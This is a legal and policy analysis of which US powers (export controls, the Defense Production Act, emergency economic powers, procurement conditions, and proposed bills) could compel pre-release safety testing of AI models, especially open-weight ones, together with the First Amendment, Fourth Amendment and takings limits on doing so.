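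These objections are serious, but a developer would struggle to act on them in time. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people generally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Few company lawyers would advise ignoring the letter while a court decided the case, and Anthropic complied and negotiated.

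### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a person in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the host's servers and only text crosses the border. To control that exchange as an export, the Commerce Department has to show that access to a running model counts as a transfer of technology.

Commerce has mostly taken the opposite view in the past. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. Although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, Commerce does not treat that possibility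 as a transfer.

The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. On this argument, a user who can query the model freely can eventually extract much of the knowledge it contains. Another argument is that the answers themselves are controlled technology when they contain information needed to build, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but says it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The letter also named the models, not any category of answer.

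Congress seems to have thought that existing export control powers did not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to it, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a more cautious approach to rented computing power. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a remote access measure, but the rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips to a data centre, so BIS did not need to claim that renting time on a chip is an export.

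The government seems to have the weaker case in the dispute over hosted models, but that dispute hardly matters for a developer that publishes weights. Someone in Toronto who downloads a model receives the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology. Commerce could more easily argue that uploading weights is an export than that a chat with a hosted model is. However, a different rule protects open models.

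### The exclusion for published technology

Most export controls do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is already public. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, material counts as published when people can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". They can obtain it through subscriptions, libraries, open conferences or a public website (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face under a permissive licence fit this description well.

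A more restrictive licence could weaken a developer's legal position. Moonshot's conditions on businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 probably wouldn't, because they limit how those businesses make money more than whether they may pass on a copy. An American developer that made every user promise not to share the weights would have a much weaker case, because that promise would restrict further dissemination in exactly the way the regulation describes.

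The exclusion has two exceptions that are useful precedents. One covers files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its main parts. The other covers some encryption software. For years, a developer that published strong encryption source code had to email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. Commerce dropped this requirement in 2021 for code that uses standard methods. The email did not delay publication, which needed no official approval. The requirement applied to companies, universities and hobbyists alike, and it is probably the closest American precedent for requiring people who publish model weights to notify the government.

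Commerce wrote these exceptions into its own regulations, so it could try to write another for weights above some level of cyber ability. So far, it has instead left open-weight models out of its controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category, 4E091, only for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Reddie attributes the exclusion of open models to the difficulty of containing weights once they are public.

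The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that category 4E091 was removed, so the control list no longer has a special entry for model weights, open or closed.

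Commerce could create a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS has for items it has not yet classified, so that every developer would at least know what level of ability concerned the government. The entry would not cover weights that were already public unless Commerce also changed the exclusion.

### A letter that arrives before the upload

The exclusion does not protect a model's weights until the developer publishes them, so an "is-informed" letter could do the most to force a test before publication.

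Suppose an American start-up offers a new model through its own servers on 1 March and promises to release the weights on 12 March. On 5 March, the Commerce Department tells the company in writing that it needs a licence to export them. Anyone abroad could download the weights from a public site, so Commerce would treat the upload as an export to the whole world. It could then offer a licence on the condition that CAISI first retrains the model as an attacker would and tests the result. To release the weights, the start-up would have to submit the model and wait for the result and approval, even though the export-control power does not include a testing programme.

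If the company posted the weights on 12 March anyway, Commerce would argue that they were still unpublished when the upload began, so the company had exported them without a licence. The company would reply that posting the weights made them public, which ended export control at that moment. The regulation's wording slightly favours Commerce, because it exempts material that "has been made available". But this reading would require a licence to publish almost any controlled technology for the first time, which Commerce has not traditionally required.

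An older edition of Commerce's official guidance supports the company. Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* reproduces answers telling researchers that they didn't need permission to publish, because the planned publication would make their results public. They could even send an unpublished paper to a foreign journal without a licence if they intended it to be published once accepted. The guidance covered research papers, and a government lawyer would say that a working hacking tool is different. It still shows that Commerce long looked at the intention to publish and did not require approval first. A court would also have to consider free-speech objections to requiring a licence for publication.

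Even if Commerce could not forbid publication, it has a stronger case for controlling who handles the weights beforehand, and that might be enough to get developers to agree to testing. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including people who might be needed to fix the problem. A start-up with several foreign engineers could find half its team unable to work on its own model, and would probably agree to a test so that they could resume work.

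The power has gaps that no court ruling would close. A letter can't reach an anonymous group, and it will usually arrive too late if a company announces a model and posts the weights on the same day. A developer could also try to avoid the controls by giving the weights only to people it had confirmed were Americans or permanent residents, which would not be an export. That restriction would fail once any recipient reposted the weights. Fundamental research that universities intend to publish is also excluded.

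Most importantly, a letter of this kind works only on developers in the United States. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control is effective only on something kept in one place. It notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the ban, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights days later. Commerce could not have blocked either release, because Chinese companies that publish their own models from China are not exporting from the United States.

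The shutdown may also have made those models more attractive. European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build up Europe's own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A hospital in Munich, for example, would have had good reason to switch to a downloadable model if it had lost access to Fable overnight.

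Once a model's weights are published, the government has to control something else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a developer would want for training a leading model.

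Export licensing gives Washington some influence over Chinese developers that rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case and could in theory grant a licence only if the developer agreed to have its next model tested. But the bureau's stated aim is to weaken these companies' ability to train advanced models, so it has little room to offer them chips in exchange for testing. A developer that expected to lose access to the chips anyway would have no reason to submit its model.

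### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's October 2023 requirement that AI developers report what they were building rested on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry to meet defence needs. Section 705, which Biden used, allows the president to demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

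Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of their own tests for dangerous abilities. The same requirements applied to developers who planned to publish their weights.

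In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make this routine. A company that planned a training run above the threshold within the next six months would have had to notify BIS each quarter and then answer its questions, normally within 30 days. The rule would have required companies to report test results but not to run any particular test, and it would not have let BIS delay a release. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

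The revocation ended Biden's policy but did not change the statute, so a later president could issue a similar order. But most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. A new reporting order would need a later extension to be in force when officials sent out their questions.

While the Defense Production Act is in force, section 705 is a sound basis for a duty to report. Officials have long used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and asking about a model's hacking ability is not so different from asking about a factory's output. This weakens the objection, raised by critics of the 2023 order, that Congress meant the law for steel and ammunition, not for routine supervision of software.

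The same section is harder to apply to testing. It allows the government to inspect a company's premises and property as well as its records, so a government lawyer could argue that unreleased weights are property and that running them in a laboratory counts as inspection. A developer would answer that the power to inspect a factory does not allow officials to take the machinery away, rebuild it and see what damage it can do, which is roughly what a worst-case test of an open model involves. The developer seems to have the better argument.

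Officials could instead use the Act's best-known power, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. If a company sells access to a model, agencies could perhaps insist on getting it first. But this power suits goods in short supply, such as vaccines or engine parts, where serving one buyer makes another wait. An open model can be copied without limit, so giving one to the NSA does not require the developer to keep it from anyone else, and the power offers no clear basis for delaying the model's release. Suppliers can also generally refuse orders for things they do not supply, and a university laboratory that has never sold anything could make that argument.

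### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can investigate, regulate or prohibit many transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He can also require people to keep records of those transactions and report them.

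The reporting power could be of some limited use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Such a rule could give officials early notice that a foreign developer was preparing a model, even if the developer intended to publish it and had no interest in talking to the US government. The cloud company's report would show that a training run was under way, but reveal little about what the finished model could do.

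Using the Act to delay an open release would be much harder. If an American company trains a model with its own money on its own computers, it is unclear which foreign interest the president would be regulating before the first foreign user downloads it. The Berman Amendment also explicitly bars the president from using these powers to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. Legion LegalTech has already raised this argument about Fable in its lawsuit.

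Published weights seem a stronger case for the exemption than Fable does. The Treasury Department reads the exemption as covering material that already exists, not material made to order for a foreign customer. Fable's answers are made to order, while a set of weights is finished before anyone asks for it and is the same for everybody, like a book or a recording. The government would argue that weights are run by a computer, not read by people. That is a fair distinction, but TikTok was also software, and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the app. The exemption doesn't cover material subject to certain other export controls, so the government might be able to get around it by first placing weights under one of those controls.

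The Supreme Court has since declined to read the Act as a general grant of economic power. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held that the president's authority to regulate imports in an emergency does not include the authority to impose tariffs. The case did not concern AI, but the Act mentions neither tariffs nor safety testing, and a court that wanted explicit wording to authorize tariffs would probably want it for mandatory testing too.

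Presidents have also used the Act to keep out foreign technology. A 2019 order on information and communications technology from foreign adversaries is the basis for the action against Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Harvard Law Review's essay calls that order a poor basis for restricting Fable because it was written for imports. The order fits a Chinese open-weight model better, and Commerce could use it to bar American hosts from offering such a model until it passes a test. The developer might cooperate to keep its American users, or it might ignore the condition and release the model from China.

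### Conditions on government purchases

The government can mostly set its own terms when it buys something. An agency could refuse to buy any AI model unless the developer had submitted it to CAISI, reported its own test results and allowed 30 days for the review. A company that disliked these terms could sell to someone else, so the legal difficulties are smaller than with any power that applies nationwide.

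The Trump administration already attaches conditions to the models it buys. In July 2025, it ordered agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A test for hacking ability would be easier to define and defend than those principles.

The government can also stop doing business with a developer. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove reports that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, so the threat was serious. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was fighting it in court when the export letter arrived. A testing requirement that agencies publish in advance and apply to every bidder would be much easier to defend in court than a punishment for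 one company.

The law limits the conditions the government can add to a contract. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against covid-19, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement because it went beyond the economical and efficient purchasing that the law allows a president to promote. A testing condition that covers only the model an agency is buying should easily meet this standard, but requiring a supplier to submit every model it makes for testing, including those it gives away to the public, would look more like regulating the company than setting a term of the purchase.

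The government often has no contract with an open-source developer to which it could attach a testing condition, because an agency can download the weights without paying or asking anyone. The company that installs the model on government computers or hosts it for an agency does sign a contract, and could agree in it to supply only open models that CAISI had tested. This would push Amazon and Microsoft to ask for tests of the models they offer. But CAISI can test a model after its weights are public, so the condition would ensure testing before federal use, not before release. To get a model tested before release, the government would have to offer the developer something worth delaying the launch for, such as a large contract for support and customisation. Amazon might accept such an offer for the successor to Ergo, but an anonymous group or a company in Beijing would not.

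### What each power could require of a developer

The table entries are judgements about how each power would apply under the law as of early December 2026, setting aside any constitutional objections.

| Power | To report | To submit to testing | To wait for the result | To obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control, hosted closed model | Yes, in a licence application | Possible as a licence condition | Worked on Anthropic in June, but the legal basis is doubtful | Same as for waiting |
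| Export control, American weights not yet published | Yes, in a licence application | Possible as a licence condition | Possible, but publication itself may not need a licence | Same as for waiting |
| Export control, weights already published | Only if Commerce changes the exclusion | No | Too late | Too late |
| Defense Production Act, if in force | Yes | Doubtful | No clear power | No clear power |
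| Emergency economic powers, American developer | Only for dealings with a foreign interest | Doubtful | Unlikely, because of the exemption for informational materials | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Emergency economic powers, foreign model on American hosts | Yes, from the host | Only by bargaining with the developer | Could delay hosting, not publication | Could cover hosting, not publication |
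| Government purchasing | Yes, from contractors | Yes, from contractors | Yes, before federal use | Yes, for federal use only |

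## Constitutional limits on compulsory testing and on delaying publication

The First Amendment bars Congress, state legislatures and federal agencies from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts review most restrictions on speech at one of two levels. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary, and it often wins. Neither test applies to a law that doesn't affect speech.

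The first question for any testing law is therefore whether publishing model weights is speech. No American court appears to have decided this. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Fable letter raised a related question, but the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

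Lawyers on both sides rely on older cases about computer code. Most of those cases distinguish source code, which people write, from object code, which machines run.

| Case | Holding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption source code is expression, and the government could not require a licence to publish it. No view on object code. | The court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it has no legal force |
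| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | The First Amendment protects source code, with intermediate scrutiny for rules aimed at what the code does | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code can both be speech between programmers, but the government may ban a program because of what it makes a computer do | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |
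| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, February 2026) | Code is covered only when the use at issue expresses ideas | Binding in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, with a Supreme Court petition pending |

The 2026 case, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, concerned a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Writing for the court, Krause (2026) rejected the company's argument that all code is speech. A judge must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add the missing facts.

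Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that some code is speech. But a developer in those states would now have to explain what its weights communicate before a judge would consider whether a testing rule went too far.

In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argues that the decision conflicts with *Junger*, under which code's function affects how far the government may regulate it, but not whether it is speech. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Meanwhile, a federal court in Florida has adopted the Third Circuit's test in a dispute over California's gun-file rules. The plaintiffs continue that dispute in CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint*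 (2026).

OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are all headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, where *Bernstein* is no longer precedent. A judge there could follow any of the other three courts.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the fullest case that weights are not speech. An engineer can read a short Python program and see what its author meant, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which is also unreadable in raw form, but replies that weights are still used primarily to run the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. They overstate their support from *Bernstein*, though.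 They read it as ruling out protection for object code, but the court expressed no opinion on that question.

*Corley* offers developers a better argument because the Second Circuit accepted that even object code can inform a programmer, and researchers study weights directly to learn how a model works. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies instead on the public's right to receive information and on the editorial choices developers make in training. A Lawfare article goes further and argues that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, says export controls on such models threaten free expression.

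The editorial argument draws on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression. A developer also selects text and shapes its model's output. But the developer doesn't choose each answer, and Justice Barrett asked in *Moody* whether a decision left to an AI tool would still be a human's expressive choice. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the case settled.

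Rozenshtein allows two exceptions: somebody might publish weights to protest AI regulation, and a restriction on weights might stop people from using a model to speak. He thought the second exception would rarely matter because most users rely on hosted models. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because many businesses now run open models on their own machines.

Courts will most likely protect publication of weights in some circumstances and apply intermediate scrutiny to rules aimed at what a model can do. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university that publishes weights with a paper and invites others to examine them has a fairly good claim to protection, while an anonymous group that uploads a model with its refusals removed and says nothing about it has a poor one.

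### How far courts defer on national security

The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best guide to how judges would treat the government's security arguments. The justices upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American operation or see it effectively banned. They applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction that China might exploit users' data, without requiring proof that it had done so. They also said that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy. Courts would probably reject, on similar grounds, a developer's argument against testing that relied on open models not yet having caused a catastrophe.

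The decision was narrow. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and they stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Their reasoning rested on a foreign adversary's control of an app with 170 million American users, a concern that an American start-up does not raise. They also deferred to Congress, which had acted after years of official investigation and failed negotiations with the company. Courts might defer less to an agency that wrote to a developer on a few hours' notice.

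The government would also find it hard to defend a testing law by pointing to a classified threshold that the developer's lawyers had never seen. The Court based its decision on the public record and ignored the classified evidence, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to approve of that. The government would do better to rely on published results, such as CAISI's assessments of Chinese models.

The Court treated it as settled that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Moonshot, operating from Beijing, could not challenge an American testing rule under the First Amendment, but an American host that wanted to distribute Kimi K3 or an American user who wanted to download it could try.

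The law in *TikTok* was content-neutral, and the wording of a testing law would affect whether it was too. A rule covering every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be neutral, but it would include many harmless models. A rule for models that can write exploits would fit the danger better, but developers could argue that it singled out one subject. The government would answer, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the model could make a computer do. That answer is weaker for biology, where the dangerous output is often text for a person to read. A law that made permission to publish depend on a model's political opinions would almost certainly face strict scrutiny.

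### Testing with no delay

Suppose Congress required developers to give CAISI a copy of every very capable model by the day of release, but let them publish whenever they liked. The rule would not stop or delay publication, so the law on prior restraint would not apply. Developers who challenged the rule in court would have to object to what it made them say or hand over.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to other rules on commercial speech under *Central Hudson* (1980). The Supreme Court narrowed the easier *Zauderer* test in 2018, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions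 for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that the same disclosure requirement can now have very different chances of being upheld depending on which test a judge chooses.

A lawsuit over a California law shows how uncertain these constitutional limits are. xAI sued to block the law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it, but Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its First Amendment claim. xAI has appealed.

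A law that asked only for test scores and technical facts would be easier to defend than one that made developers assess in writing whether their models were safe. A presentation to Kentucky legislators by Coleman (2026) cites *NetChoice v. Bonta* for the point that courts often strike down demands for subjective or overly burdensome disclosures. In that case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children, even though the state argued that the reports would stay confidential. A promise to keep AI safety reports secret would therefore not be enough by itself to save a law that required them.

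Requiring developers to hand over a model looks more like an inspection than a restriction on speech, because weights in a government laboratory carry no message to anyone. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches therefore become relevant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records in front of a neutral decision-maker. A testing law should give developers the same chance before it punishes them for refusing.

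The government's best argument is that everyone remains free to publish and that its testers learn things about attacks that no developer could discover alone. Developers would reply that paperwork can also deter publication, especially by hobbyists, who also have a recognised right to speak anonymously. The government could answer much of this objection by setting a high threshold and letting developers submit weights under a pseudonym. The rule would then probably survive, even if a court held that weights are speech.

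### Publication after a fixed wait

Suppose the developer must submit the model 30 days before publication and may publish on day 31 whatever the testers find. This compulsory wait seems to be a prior restraint, which is a government order that stops or delays speech before publication. But courts worry most about officials who can refuse permission to publish, and no official could do that here. A judge might therefore treat the wait as a content-neutral rule on timing and apply intermediate scrutiny, though no court has decided this question for software.

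Developers could cite cases about demonstrations, such as a 2005 Sixth Circuit decision that struck down a rule in Dearborn, Michigan, requiring 30 days' notice for a march, partly because the city had not shown that it needed that long. The comparison is imperfect because a march about this week's news may be pointless next month, while delayed model weights still work, though they lose some commercial value. The government would still have to justify the length of the delay. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in a week, so a developer's lawyer would ask why the next test needed four weeks. The government could answer that hostile retraining takes longer.

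If a bad test result could not stop publication, the government would also have to show that the wait achieved something. Its strongest argument is that defenders would get a head start, since nobody can recall published weights. It would need evidence that officials passed on warnings quickly, because the delay would be hard to defend if reports sat unread until it ended.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a design of this kind, in which CAISI must evaluate a model but cannot block it, and the developer may release it if CAISI misses the deadline. The institute says the requirement would have little force unless CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The automatic deadline would help the rule in court, because a late evaluation would not hold up a developer's release. Letting officials extend the deadline at will would remove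 that advantage and make the rule much more like a licence.

A short publication delay for a small class of powerful models would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but if weights are speech, a 30-day delay for everyone who publishes them probably would not.

### Publication only with approval

Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government must prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect this burden to apply if the government forbids scientists to publish AI research. They put approval of models in a less demanding category, which they call administrative prior restraint, and think courts would probably allow it with the right procedures.

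Those procedures come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period. To block a film after that, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it, and the court must rule promptly. Under these rules, CAISI could hold a model's weights for, say, 20 days, and the government would then have to sue or let the developer publish them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system needs fewer safeguards, but still needs clear standards and access to the courts. If the government made its August framework compulsory without publishing the standards, the framework would probably be unconstitutional under either case.

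In the best-known precedent for blocking dangerous technical information, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. By the same reasoning, a judge might block the release of an open model that could help novices make a pathogen, but would find it hard to see irreparable harm if people could already download an equally capable Chinese model.

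Courts have also avoided deciding whether export licensing can restrain publication. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a challenge to arms-export licensing because the rules did not cover what the plaintiff wanted to publish. Today, the exclusion for published technology keeps most such disputes out of court. Harvard Law Review says this exclusion puts First Amendment values into the regulations, so removing model weights from it would invite the First Amendment challenge that Commerce has so far avoided.

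The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that models are information products, closer to publications than to medicines, and that American law normally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of licensing it in advance. It adds that requiring official permission for release makes technical decisions political. The administration's treatment of Anthropic gives some support to that concern, because officials who can block dangerous models can also use that power against companies that have displeased the White House.

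The government's best reply is that punishing a developer after a model's release works badly. A court can make a newspaper pay for a libel, but damages from a developer would not retrieve a model that criminals had already copied. This argument is strong when applied to the few models that could cause mass casualties and have no downloadable equivalent. An approval law limited to those models might survive if it included *Freedman* procedures. Courts would probably strike down a general licensing requirement for publishing weights if they treated weights as speech. If they did not, developers would have to rely on due process, which normally requires notice and a hearing. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law in either case, because courts expect clear authority from Congress for rules of such importance.

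### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can violate the First Amendment without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them of its power to recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had not complied voluntarily. The Court unanimously reaffirmed the rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court said this could be coercion, whether viewed as a threat or an inducement.

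The principle is settled, but where its boundary lies is still unclear. Many courts use four factors, listed by the Congressional Research Service (2024): the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* notes that the lower court in the NRA case thought the last factor was perhaps the most important.

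Suppose an American start-up plans to publish its model's weights on Friday. On Tuesday a CAISI engineer calls, says the model can break into a common type of router, and recommends waiting until the manufacturer has a fix. The engineer has no power to punish the company and mentions no penalty, so this is persuasion. On Wednesday a senior Commerce official calls, asks the company not to publish, and adds that it would be a shame if the start-up went through what Anthropic did in June. Commerce can issue export letters, the reference to Anthropic is plainly a threat, and the company cancels the release within the hour. If publishing the weights is speech, all four factors point to coercion.

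OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 is a harder case. The Commerce Department had just used its export powers against Anthropic, but OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, which would make it difficult to argue later that the company had felt threatened. Objecting in writing at the time would help a developer keep its legal options open.

Even the start-up might struggle to get a remedy. *Vullo* concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, so a court that did not regard weights as speech would reject the claim, and the developer would have to show that Commerce had broken another law. Damages are also unlikely. In 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator in the NRA's own suit was immune from paying them, and the Supreme Court has made such claims against federal officials almost impossible. The start-up could realistically ask only for an order to stop the threats. Researchers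 who had hoped to download the model would find it even harder to get a remedy, because *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) requires people in their position to show that official pressure, rather than the company's own judgement, caused their loss.

### Trade secrets in the testers' hands

A developer that submits a model for testing gives officials something valuable to its competitors. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data in order to register its pesticides. The Court held that the agency could owe compensation for disclosing data whose confidentiality the law had explicitly guaranteed. The agency owed nothing for data that Monsanto had submitted knowing it might be disclosed, because the company had accepted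 that condition in return for permission to sell.

Congress might try to impose the same bargain on AI developers by making disclosure a condition of releasing a model. Developers would have a good argument against this in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for property. Nobody currently needs permission to publish a model, so publishing one seems more like selling raisins than registering a pesticide. No court has applied either case to model weights.

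Testing is probably not a taking of the developer's property if officials keep the model secret and use it only for testing. Leaking the model, or sharing it with another company without consent, could be a taking. Even then, the usual remedy is compensation, so a takings claim would seldom stop a test.

Open developers have less to lose, since publication ends trade-secret protection for what they publish. If a start-up submits its weights on 1 March and posts them on 12 March, it could lose at most 11 days of secrecy through a taking. That might still matter if a rival got the model first, but the loss would be small compared with a closed developer's. Training data, training code and records of failed safeguards can remain secret after publication, and xAI's challenge to the California law is partly about such information. A testing law could avoid most of the dispute by asking open developers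 only for the weights and the instructions needed to run and retrain them. It should also require testers to delete their copy if the developer decides not to publish, because those weights would still be a trade secret.

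## What Congress and the states have required or proposed

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't require anything of a private company unless Congress has given the president that power. Congress could pass a single law that requires developers to submit models for testing, fines those that refuse, gives developers a right of appeal and funds the testers, but it had not done so by early December 2026. California already requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires anyone to hand over a model.

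### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The clearest federal testing mandate is in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and, on request, give the department the system's code, weights and training data. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

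The bill does not exempt open models. Its definition of "deploy" explicitly includes releasing an open-source system, so a developer would have to join the programme before publishing the system's weights.

The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it gives officials no power to block a release because of a bad result. The department would try to jailbreak the model, look for signs that it deceives its operators, and give the developer a formal report. The bill doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. If participating means answering the department's requests, a developer could hand over its weights and publish them the next day. If it means waiting until the tests are finished, officials could delay a release for months by working slowly. The bill has no appeal procedure, so a developer would have to challenge a delay under general administrative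 law. The bill also authorises no money for the testers.

Some of the definitions are too broad for a testing programme. The incidents that the department must assess include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could predict. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary mistakes. This breadth matters less because the results would mainly inform Congress, not decide whether a model could be released. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

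Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The idea has some further support in the Senate, where a much larger AI bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation programme, under the same titles as in S. 2938.

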